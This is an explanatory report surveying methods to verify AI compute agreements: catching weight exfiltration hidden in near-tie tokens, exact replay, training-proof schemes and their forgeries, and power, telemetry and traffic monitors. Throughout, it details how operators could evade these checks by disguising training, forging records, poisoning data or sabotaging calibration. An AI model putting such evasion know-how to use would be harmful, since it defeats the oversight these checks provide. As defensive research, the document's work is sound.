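A smuggler who hides data in only a few tokens of each answer may never trigger an alarm on any single answer. The verifier therefore has to add up weak evidence over many answers, but if it keeps testing for long enough, chance alone will eventually trigger a false alarm against an honest prover. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of a false alarm however long monitoring continues.

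The test works like a series of bets against the prover's honesty. The verifier first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch at a position where the winning token was well ahead of the runner-up, since rounding rarely causes such mismatches. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain one. The verifier starts with a stake of 1. At the largest bet the test allows, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the prover is honest, the verifier expects to break even at best, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

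The verifier chooses the size of each bet from earlier answers and raises the alarm when its stake reaches 200. A theorem by Jean Ville shows that someone who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever multiplying their money by 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add 0.5% for the risk of mismeasuring the honest rate, for a total of 1%. They run seven such series of bets, each with a different definition of "well ahead", and average the stakes.

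They tested this on four models, using 250 honest answers for calibration and drawing 1,000 random sequences from the answers to another 250 prompts. A smuggler who hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token without knowing the seed was always caught, typically after six to 14 answers. A smuggler who knew the seed could restrict the messages to near-ties between words, such as "glad" and "happy". The table shows how often the test caught this second smuggler within 250 answers at the two higher rates they tried.

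| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Caught at the middle rate (bits per token) | Caught at the highest rate (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 45.9% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0% (0.024) | 1.7% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different part and change the result a lot. This would cause more mismatches even without cheating, and a smuggler could hide data among them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The result is still worrying because most frontier models are mixtures of experts. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU cluster would leak a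 terabyte in under eight days.

None of the honest sequences caused a false alarm, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because all the sequences for a model came from the same 250 answers. In the same test, the three-level rule from Rinberg and colleagues raised the alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences and missed every smuggler who lacked the seed. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. They left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

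Two hundred and fifty answers is also a tiny sample for a cluster that produces hundreds of thousands every second. With more calibration data, the verifier could measure the honest rate more precisely and might notice smaller excesses, but it could not catch a smuggler who imitated the honest pattern exactly. The 1% guarantee also holds only if the calibration answers come from an honest system and later prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A prover who expects an audit could make its system noisy during calibration, so the verifier should calibrate on machines that the prover does not control.

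### Matching every bit

Smuggling in near-ties works only because the verifier can't tell which way the rounding went. Cankaya's study of bit-exact replay tries to remove that uncertainty. Using unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, Cankaya found that repeated runs agreed in every bit as long as the following stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the versions of all the software
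- the number format of the weights and the kernels that process them
- the way the model was divided among GPUs
- the batch size.

In one of the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B processed a prompt ten times on each of seven types of GPU, and the ten results were identical within each type. Results from the H100 and H200 also matched each other, but those from the A100 and H100 differed. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their contents never did. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, so the prover would have to log only one extra number per step. If the prover reads new prompts and writes answers in the same step, it must also log which of the two each request was doing and how long each request was.

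Some models with weights stored as integers did not always give identical results from run to run. Qwen3-8B in the GPTQ format did so with the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on ExLlama, a kernel that uses atomic additions, and the results began to vary. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the only large mixture-of-experts model whose results varied, had a similar problem with its 4-bit weights. An agreement could ban such kernels for inference, although training software uses atomic additions in more places.

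With exact replay, an audit either passes or fails, and the verifier no longer has to accept both "glad" and "happy" at the same point in the output. The rounding errors can also reveal undeclared work. If the prover adds extra requests to a batch, the batch size changes, which may change the last digits of the results for the declared requests. These changes would rarely alter the output tokens, so during the original run the prover would have to save a hash of some numbers from late in the calculation.

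But this signal disappeared when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, because batch size stopped having any effect. The verifier also needs the same type of GPU to detect a wrong batch size. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, a wrong batch size made hardly more difference than the change of GPU. Using the wrong version of the attention calculation, one of the model's main operations, made about ten times as much difference.

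### Imitating a GPU in software

A verifier may not have or trust the prover's type of GPU. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. Some of these steps follow no published standard. For example, NVIDIA's chips approximate exponentials with built-in tables. To reproduce their results, Cankaya ran one chip on every possible 32-bit input and saved the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table.

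Cankaya tested the program on Qwen3-4B, mostly one block of the model at a time. For the simpler type of block, it predicted every number correctly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPUs used an open library of kernels. For an attention block on the A100, with 4,000 tokens, it predicted all 71 million numbers correctly. It also matched a full pass through the model's 36 layers on the A100. The main failure was on the H100 with a 100-token prompt, where NVIDIA's standard library used a proprietary kernel and the program got 38% of the numbers from one operation wrong.

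Qwen3-4B is much smaller than frontier models, and it is not a mixture of experts. Cankaya read the code for a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 and found only types of calculation that the program could already imitate, so extending the program to that version may mostly require engineering work. Other manufacturers' chips would need their own measurements.

Imitating a GPU on ordinary processors is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample. Cankaya estimates the processors needed to replay 3,200 exchanges a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The calculation alone would keep about three high-end server processors busy, and imitating the GPU raises that at least tenfold, to 30. For ten times as many exchanges of 100,000 tokens each, Cankaya gives 275 processors before the tenfold increase, assuming they run at full speed. At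 the 60% of full speed used for the smaller estimate, the number would be about 460, or 4,600 after the increase. That is more than the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text, but a government checking a cluster worth billions could still afford it.

### Making the software predictable

The other approach is to change the prover's software so that batch size no longer affects the output. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab did this with special kernels and lost about 20% of its throughput, equivalent to losing 40,000 GPUs from a cluster of 200,000. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reports only minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels of its V4 models. If other developers can match that, overhead will no longer be much of an objection. V4 is a large mixture-of-experts model, so its kernels are also evidence that exact replay can work for frontier models.

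The disadvantage of batch-invariant kernels is that they erase the signal that could reveal extra requests in a batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require kernels whose results do depend on the batch size. A verifier may have to choose between the two kinds, depending on whether it worries more about smuggling or hidden work. I would address smuggling first, since there are other ways to measure how busy a chip is.

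If exact replay proves impractical, the parties could stop the prover from choosing between near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server could settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would leave fewer acceptable tokens. Cankaya and colleagues would instead let the gateway choose every token. The server would send the gateway about 50 candidates with their logits, and the gateway would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences and then choose one. They estimate that this would add only microseconds to the 30 milliseconds that a token normally takes. Nobody has yet tested whether the noise would make the answers worse.

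## How is a claimed training step checked?

The gateway hashes each inference request and response, but training leaves much less evidence there. A developer could load a dataset into the cluster in January and take out the trained weights in April. In between, little might cross the outside link except status messages and administrators' sessions. The records needed to check training therefore have to come from inside the cluster, where the prover controls the machines.

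The verifier can't learn much from the finished weights alone, because they are the product of perhaps 100,000 steps. Redoing every step is too expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did so would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

### What the prover has to commit

In a training step, the model predicts the text in a batch, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss. Finally, a rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

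Most optimisers also use information from earlier steps. Suppose a weight is 1.00 and its gradient is 0.5. A simple optimiser might keep a running total, shrink it by 10% at each step, add the new gradient, and subtract a tenth of the result from the weight. If the old total was 0, the new weight is 0.95, but if the old total was 2, the new total is 2.3 and the new weight is 0.77. A prover who could choose the old total afterwards could therefore claim that the same batch produced any of many different results.

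For step t, the prover therefore has to commit to:

- the weights W_t
- the optimiser's state S_t, such as the running total in the example
- the batch B_t and its place in the dataset
- the code f and its settings, including the number format and the way the work is divided among GPUs
- the random seeds r_t, which determine the order of the data and any random choices during the step.

Together they determine the next weights and the next optimiser state:

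(W_{t+1}, S_{t+1}) = f(W_t, S_t, B_t, r_t)

Before training starts, the prover commits to the code, the dataset, the seeds and the starting weights. After every step, it hashes the new weights and optimiser state and adds the hash to a chain. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so the prover can't change one without changing every entry after it.

Suppose the verifier then challenges step 41,200. The prover loads the batch, the code, and the weights and optimiser state left by step 41,199 into the auditing environment. The computers there check all of these against the commitments, and check that the committed seed selects this batch for this step. They then run the step, hash the result, and compare the hash with the prover's entry for step 41,200.

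The hashes match only if the training software gives exactly the same result every time. Otherwise the verifier has to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the recomputed weights and the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during that stretch of training. A forger can try to stay within the permitted distance.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

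Researchers first developed checkable records of training to settle who owned a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the owner saves copies of the weights from different points in training (checkpoints), along with the data used between them. To check the record, a verifier retrains a few of the segments between checkpoints. A thief who has only the finished weights should need at least as much computation to produce a convincing record as to train the model.

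Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a forgery that takes less computation. The thief invents a series of checkpoints that ends in the stolen weights. For each neighbouring pair, the thief makes small changes to some training examples until training on them leads from one checkpoint to the next. When the verifier retrains the segment on the altered examples, the result is close enough to pass. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined further forgeries and concluded that the scheme was weaker than previously thought.

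*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would save snapshots of its share of the weights at random moments. For each snapshot an inspector found, the prover would have to supply a training transcript of the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. Shavit calculates that if a prover owned 100,000 H100 chips, inspecting about 770 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations.

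Such a prover is more dangerous than a thief because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. It could also falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random starting weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed. If the prover must also commit to its data before training, it can't doctor the examples to fit a particular snapshot, because it doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce.

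Choi and colleagues added a test that needs no retraining. A model temporarily does better on text it has just seen than on comparable new text. In experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to a billion weights, this advantage was greatest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the text. If a transcript lists a batch just before a checkpoint but the advantage is missing, the prover probably skipped the batch. The tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's computing, and Choi and colleagues report that their methods detected all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

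They also say that the methods are not provably robust and are almost certain to miss changes to only a few data points. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model trained on all the declared text will show the expected advantage even if the prover secretly added other text.

### Back to replay

More recent work relies less on statistical signs and more on recomputing random parts of the run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some of the fabricated runs reused statistics from genuine training, and none of the statistical detectors tested could tell these from honest runs. Retraining random segments caught them. If a fifth of the segments are fabricated, ten random checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

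Another design, *OVIG* (2026), has a committee replay randomly chosen intervals. A company that trains a model for a client is paid only if all the chosen intervals pass.

Liu and Sharma tested replay on larger models, with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Hashing all the weights after every step would be slow, so their system multiplies them by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result. It then recomputes 1% of the steps. The chance of catching at least one false step is 63% if 100 steps are false and over 99% if 500 are. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

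However, a small program on the trainer's own computer signs the record. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption may be good enough for the research leaderboard they built, but a verifier dealing with a rival state could not make it.

### When two replays disagree

In the auditing environment, the prover's and verifier's computers may get different results for the same step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the cause without redoing the work. The paper addresses a different situation, in which a client with little computing power pays two companies to train the same model and receives two different results.

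Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and each company saved 20 checkpoints. A referee compares the hashes and finds the first interval of 5,000 steps in which they diverge. The companies rerun that interval, saving 20 checkpoints again, which narrows the dispute to 250 steps. After two more rounds, only one disputed step is left. Each company reruns less than 6% of the training in total.

The companies then list every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation where the lists differ. If its inputs match but its outputs don't, the referee recomputes that operation to see who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

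The client gets the right result as long as at least one company is honest. If both cheat in the same way, there is no dispute and nobody notices. A frontier developer would also be unwilling to hand its data and code to a second company. But the same search could work inside an auditing environment, where the two computers already belong to opposing parties. Investigators would then know which multiplication to examine, not only that the computers disagree.

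This check works only if honest computers produce identical results, down to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operations that do their additions in the same order on different types of GPU. It slowed the training of a model with a billion weights by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on the older T4. The library works only on single GPUs and with 32-bit numbers, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs and mostly smaller number formats.

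### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that a step was correct without putting its weights or data into a shared facility. *zkDL* (2023) was an early system for proving training this way. Generating the proofs is still slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a system called VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA handles only LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

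These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Their mathematics uses whole numbers, so they convert the model's numbers to a format with a fixed number of decimal places. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves statements about how a committed model performs on text chosen by an auditor, does this too. The converted calculation will not reproduce the GPU's rounding, which matters if the aim is to show which training step took place.

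*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes avoiding both problems by proving only a random sample of the operations and building the GPU's rounding rules into the proof.

Before training, the prover publishes a single hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of a training step. The description stays private. The verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the prover runs one step on them and proves that it followed the description.

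At every training step, the prover hashes six tensors in each layer: the layer's input and output, and four from its attention calculation. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that means 756 tensors and about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The hashes go into a chain. Meanwhile, the verifier's network tap hashes the messages between servers.

Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random seed that determines which steps, layers and numbers the prover must prove. The verifier reveals the seed only after signing the end of the chain, so neither side can tailor its choices to the other's. The prover reruns the chosen steps and feeds the numbers into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs public checking code and produces a proof that the checks passed. The verifier receives this proof, which is about 200 kilobytes, but never sees the numbers.

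A small example shows what the checking program does. Suppose a network has two layers, each on its own server. One row of the first layer's input is (1, 2), and one column of its weights is (3, 1). The matching output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 5 unchanged, and the first server sends the result to the second. If the verifier's seed selects this number, the program checks that:

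1. (1, 2) belongs to the committed input
2. (3, 1) belongs to the committed weights
3. the multiplication and addition give 5, with the GPU's rounding
4. 5 appears in the right place in the committed output
5. 5 also appears in the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

For each large matrix multiplication, the proposal checks 4,605 randomly chosen outputs. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^-20. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to 1%, and getting it back down to 10^-20 would take ten times as many checks.

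### Why the verifier needs its own witness

The first four checks compare the prover's records only with one another, so they can show that the numbers are consistent, but not that this cluster produced them.

Suppose a prover trained a permitted model last year and kept complete records. This year it uses the cluster to train a forbidden model and publishes last year's hashes one by one, as if the permitted run were happening now. It can answer every challenge, and even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not expose the deception, because the old calculation was real and the prover still has all the numbers.

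A tap on the cables between servers would expose a prover who published last year's training record to hide a forbidden run, because the messages on the cables would belong to the forbidden run and would not match the record. To avoid detection, the prover would have to send last year's messages over the cables again, and the forbidden run would have to work without messages between servers, which is impossible for a large model. The verifier could also contribute to the random seed at the start of training, so that a record from last year would have the wrong seed. But the seed would not expose a prover who was carrying out the permitted run at the same time on an undeclared cluster.

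Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also accept a network card that signs its own hashes as a temporary substitute for the tap, though they consider it weaker against a well-resourced prover.

Matching the tap's hashes to the training record is hard. When GPUs add up their gradients, they send partial sums instead of complete tensors, and NVIDIA's communication software can arrange the bytes differently depending on its settings. Someone would have to define a fixed layout and maintain it as the software changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the central open engineering problem.

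### Measured and projected costs

The table separates what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report from tests from what they project for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Cost to the prover | Reported from tests | Projected at 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Hashing the tensors | 1.6% to 3.3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Storing weights | none | under 0.1% |
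| Producing proofs | none | about 0.33% |
| Total | none | about 2% to 10% |

The figures for repeatable training come from a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of it came from the backward pass through the attention calculation, so longer sequences would probably slow training more. The projection for 405B applies the same percentages to a model 58 times as large.

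The projection assumes a better hashing program than the existing one. With the existing program's figures, the total would be about 3% to 12%. According to the paper, the hashing still needs testing under realistic conditions.

The projection also leaves out tensor parallelism, which frontier runs typically use and in which the GPUs in a server split each layer. In tests, NVIDIA's software did not always get the same result when it added up the same large tensors within a server, and the settings that fixed this reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate in one place that the better setting could make a step take 6% to 10% longer, and in another that the effect would probably be small because the GPUs can calculate while they wait. They propose writing a special program for these additions.

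A total of 2% to 10% is therefore optimistic for the kind of run they have in mind. But DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its deterministic kernels, which suggests that engineers can reduce the largest part of that total.

Proving a complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Checking a single operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. The projected 0.33% of a run's $100 million budget would pay for 10,000 single-operation checks, 600 checks of one or more layers, and proofs of ten complete steps. These figures depend on an assumed proving speed that may be optimistic, according to the proposal.

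The proposal estimates that a proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. It lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a complete backward pass with the GPU's real arithmetic, which nobody had done for a full language model. The target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the protocol will need a new design, so the 36-month estimate is better read as a plan than as a forecast.

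### Eighty-one terabytes

To answer a challenge, the prover needs the weights from the start of the chosen step. The proposal has the prover keep the latest 100 sets, which it says takes 81 terabytes. The multiplication is right:

405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

100 × 810 gigabytes = 81 terabytes

But this counts only the weights. To recompute the optimiser's update, the prover also needs the optimiser's state. Arun and colleagues note that for Adam, a common optimiser, the state is twice the size of the weights. Storing the weights and the state takes 243 terabytes in the same 2-byte format, or 486 terabytes in more precise 4-byte numbers. Either amount is affordable for a cluster that costs billions.

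The larger problem is that the prover would delete each set of weights less than two minutes after making it, because the proposal keeps weights for only 100 steps and assumes about one second per step. To let a verifier challenge any step of a 100,000-step run months later, the prover would have to keep 81 petabytes of weights, plus the optimiser's state.

Repeatable training reduces the storage needed. The prover could save one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 100 in total, and recompute the steps in between when necessary. The same 243 to 486 terabytes would then cover the entire run. An average challenge would require recomputing about 500 steps, which would take roughly eight minutes on the original cluster.

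### What a verified step supports

Verified steps are good evidence of how much computing a declared run used, which matters for some rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In the proposal, each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is still below the declared limit.

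A prover could try to evade such a limit by training a larger model than it declared, but then the shapes of the committed weights or the messages between servers would be wrong. If it ran extra steps, the tap would count too many exchanges of gradients. It could also use more data than it declared. If it used ten times as much, nine out of ten steps would use undeclared examples, so one random check would have a 10% chance of missing the deception, and two checks would have a 1% chance. Detecting 10% extra data with the same 99% confidence would take 49 checks.

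Checking a random sample of steps supports the claim that most steps used the committed data and followed the committed procedure. But if just one step in a 100,000-step run is false, a verifier that samples 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of finding it.

A single false step can hide a lot of training. In a run of 100,000 steps, the prover could replace the weights at step 50,000 with those of a much more capable model trained elsewhere, then continue honestly. The other 99,999 steps would pass, but the claimed compute total would be far too low. The verifier should therefore also compare neighbouring checkpoints, because swapped weights would differ from the previous checkpoint far more than ordinary training could explain. Early work on proof-of-learning did this by checking the largest changes first. The prover could replace the weights gradually, but that would take many false steps.

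False alarms are a problem here too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would suffer 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. If each error corrupts a different step, a sample of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include between one and ten that an honest prover could not reproduce.

Even if every training step is correct, the dataset may contain forbidden material, such as stolen books or instructions for making weapons. A commitment fixes the dataset but doesn't show what is in it. Under the proposal, the prover could run a public classifier on random samples of the data and prove that the classifier flags less than a certain share of them. This check can detect a dataset full of forbidden material, but is much less likely to detect a few hundred forbidden documents.

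A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a certain trigger. Liu and Sharma cite research that found the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. If the poisoned text is in the committed dataset, the prover can train on it as declared and pass every check. To detect the backdoor, the verifier would have to find the poisoned text or test the model for the behaviour.

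A verified run does not rule out a second one, as Shavit notes. The tap would detect a second run that used the cables between monitored servers, but not fine-tuning of a finished model that fits in a single server. Such fine-tuning could quickly remove the model's safety training. To guard against this, the verifier can check that the model answering customers has the same hash as the weights at the end of the verified run. This protects the customers, but the prover could still use the altered model in secret.

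### Runs that do not fit the proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and it does not yet cover mixtures of experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. The token determines which ones, so the prover can't describe the whole calculation in advance. It would have to commit to which weights are used at every step and declare a rule for breaking ties. The contents of the messages between servers would also depend on which weights are used, making the tap's hashes even harder to interpret. The computation needed for proving should depend mainly on the weights in use, so a mixture of experts could take less computation to check than a dense model of the same total size.

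Reinforcement learning is harder to check. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the scores determine how the weights change. The prover can't commit to the training data beforehand because the model writes it during training. Shavit noted this difficulty in 2023.

The 2026 proposal would have the prover commit to the random seeds for each answer. A verifier could then recompute some answers with the weights in use at the time, and check their scores and the resulting update. Checking a sampled training step would therefore require checking an inference exchange. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed test decides whether an answer is right. If another model does the scoring, the verifier also needs a verified history of that model.

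The tap can't monitor the fast links between GPUs inside a server. With tensor parallelism, much of the communication takes place over these links, so the verifier has only the prover's hashes of that traffic. An environment on the GPUs might be able to sign such hashes, but according to the proposal, NVIDIA's current version lacks the necessary interface and speed.

Developers increasingly spread a training run over several data centres. The sites have to exchange gradients, which makes part of the training visible to the gateways. If a site sent one uncompressed 2-byte number for each of 405 billion weights, a single exchange would be 810 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take about 11 seconds at 600 gigabits per second, Cankaya's estimate of the combined rate for all the answers leaving a data centre with 200,000 GPUs.

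The verifier would also need taps at every site, with clocks and hashes that agree, even where different companies or governments control the links. If one site refused a tap, a verifier at another site could still hash the gradients arriving from the first, but could not recompute them without that site's records.

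## What can a verifier learn from measurements inside the cluster?

Replay can show that a declared exchange or training step happened, but it can't rule out that the same chips also did other work. To look for undeclared work, a verifier needs measurements from inside the cluster. These range from the electricity a chip uses to the numbers in its memory. Measurements that reveal more about the work also tend to reveal more of the prover's secrets, so the least revealing ones would probably be the easiest to agree on.

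### Power draw

Power consumption measured from outside the building is weak evidence. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100 GPUs draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice such a load but could not tell from its size that it came from AI. An operator can also generate its own power.

A sensor on a GPU's own supply cable is more informative. Unlike inference, training includes an optimiser update. During the update, the chip spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

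In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of one H200 GPU. The coil senses the magnetic field of the current, so the prover's software can't falsify the reading. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

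They then disguised training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised each disguised workload as training, first with no disguised examples in its training data and then with examples of the other three disguises.

| Disguise | No experience of disguises | Experience of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimiser update into chunks | 100% | 100% |
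| Throttling the GPU | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA trains so few weights that its optimiser update is very short. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip during the update, which raised the last figure to 98–100%. But they designed the rule to catch this disguise, and an operator who knew the rule might find a way around it.

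In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguised workloads misclassified all of the declared prompt reading as training. The version trained without them made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The 97% accuracy may therefore not carry over to a different set-up.

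Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The verifier first records the current while the GPU does each kind of declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling). It then fits a statistical model to these recordings and raises an alarm when later readings differ too much from them. In a test with a model of 168 million weights, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

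It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs with a sensor on each would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy GPUs could be higher, because the 8.8 hours included only about 28 minutes of inference.

The prover could also sabotage the reference recordings by secretly training while the verifier makes them. Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all of the hidden run that was hardest to detect, in which training and inference shared the GPU, and raised no extra false alarms. It still recognised undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a verifier who tested it only on such training would have found nothing wrong. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared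 work.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. Non-AI calculations kept it in alarm almost continuously.

One sensor for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than one per GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that tracks the regular rhythm of a training run in the building's total power draw. Kimpson reports that the detector finds training hidden in declared inference, but so far only in simulations.

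Power readings could reveal confidential details of a model, even though they contain no text or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered model architectures and even weights from physical signals. To limit this risk, a prover could reasonably insist on a slow sensor, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well at 1/256 of the sampling rate.

### Chip telemetry

GPUs also have built-in sensors, and NVIDIA's management software reports how busy the chip is, its memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds, and how much data it exchanges with the rest of the machine. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work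 as training. These results cover nearly all the runs, including hundreds of disguised ones, although the paper in one place describes them as results for undisguised work.

The classifier also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. Its accuracy was above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. Its final average accuracy was 95.2% on kinds of disguise it had not encountered before, excluding attacks by operators who knew how it worked. Such an operator could run a copy of the classifier and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Attacks that used knowledge of the classifier evaded the fourth-round version up to 94% of the time. After it was retrained on some of these attacks, the classifier detected between 43% and 87%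 of the others. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several GPUs.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. If the prover owns the cluster, its software collects the readings and could replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say that a verifier would need protected counters, signed readings and attested monitoring software. Their method is more useful today for a cloud company watching its customers, who can disguise their work but don't control the monitoring.

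The nine readings reveal little about what a model is processing, but more detailed telemetry can reveal a lot. *RouteScan* (2026) used a profiler, a tool that records individual operations on the GPU, to measure how a mixture-of-experts model distributed tokens among its experts. These measurements helped distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from this kind of routing information. A verifier that requests more detailed telemetry to catch cheating may therefore also gain access to customers' conversations.

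### How much the chips communicate

Copies of a model that are training together must combine their gradients regularly, but copies that answer requests don't need to communicate with one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. One set of gradients takes up about 1.34 terabytes. If each copy sends and receives a full set every ten seconds, it transfers roughly 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs answering text requests needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second.

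A monitor that counts bytes can distinguish large-scale training from inference without recording any content. A verifier can also roughly estimate how many weights the model has from the size of the gradient exchanges, unless the prover compresses or pads the traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured network traffic between two machines with two A100 GPUs each. Traffic was 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during training. It averaged about 10 kilobytes per second while the machines answered text requests and peaked at 700 kilobytes per second during image generation. They suggest a threshold of 1 megabyte per second to distinguish training from inference on this set-up.

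They also tried to stay under the threshold by training with DiLoCo, in which each machine works alone for many steps before the machines combine their results. Exchanging results every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor detected.

The parties could slow the links down instead of watching them. The cluster would consist of small groups like the 128-chip one described earlier, with very slow links between them. This reveals almost nothing about the prover's work, but it makes loading a model difficult. At 1 megabyte per second, 140 gigabytes of weights (70 billion weights at two bytes each) would take about 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which could check them and send them on faster.

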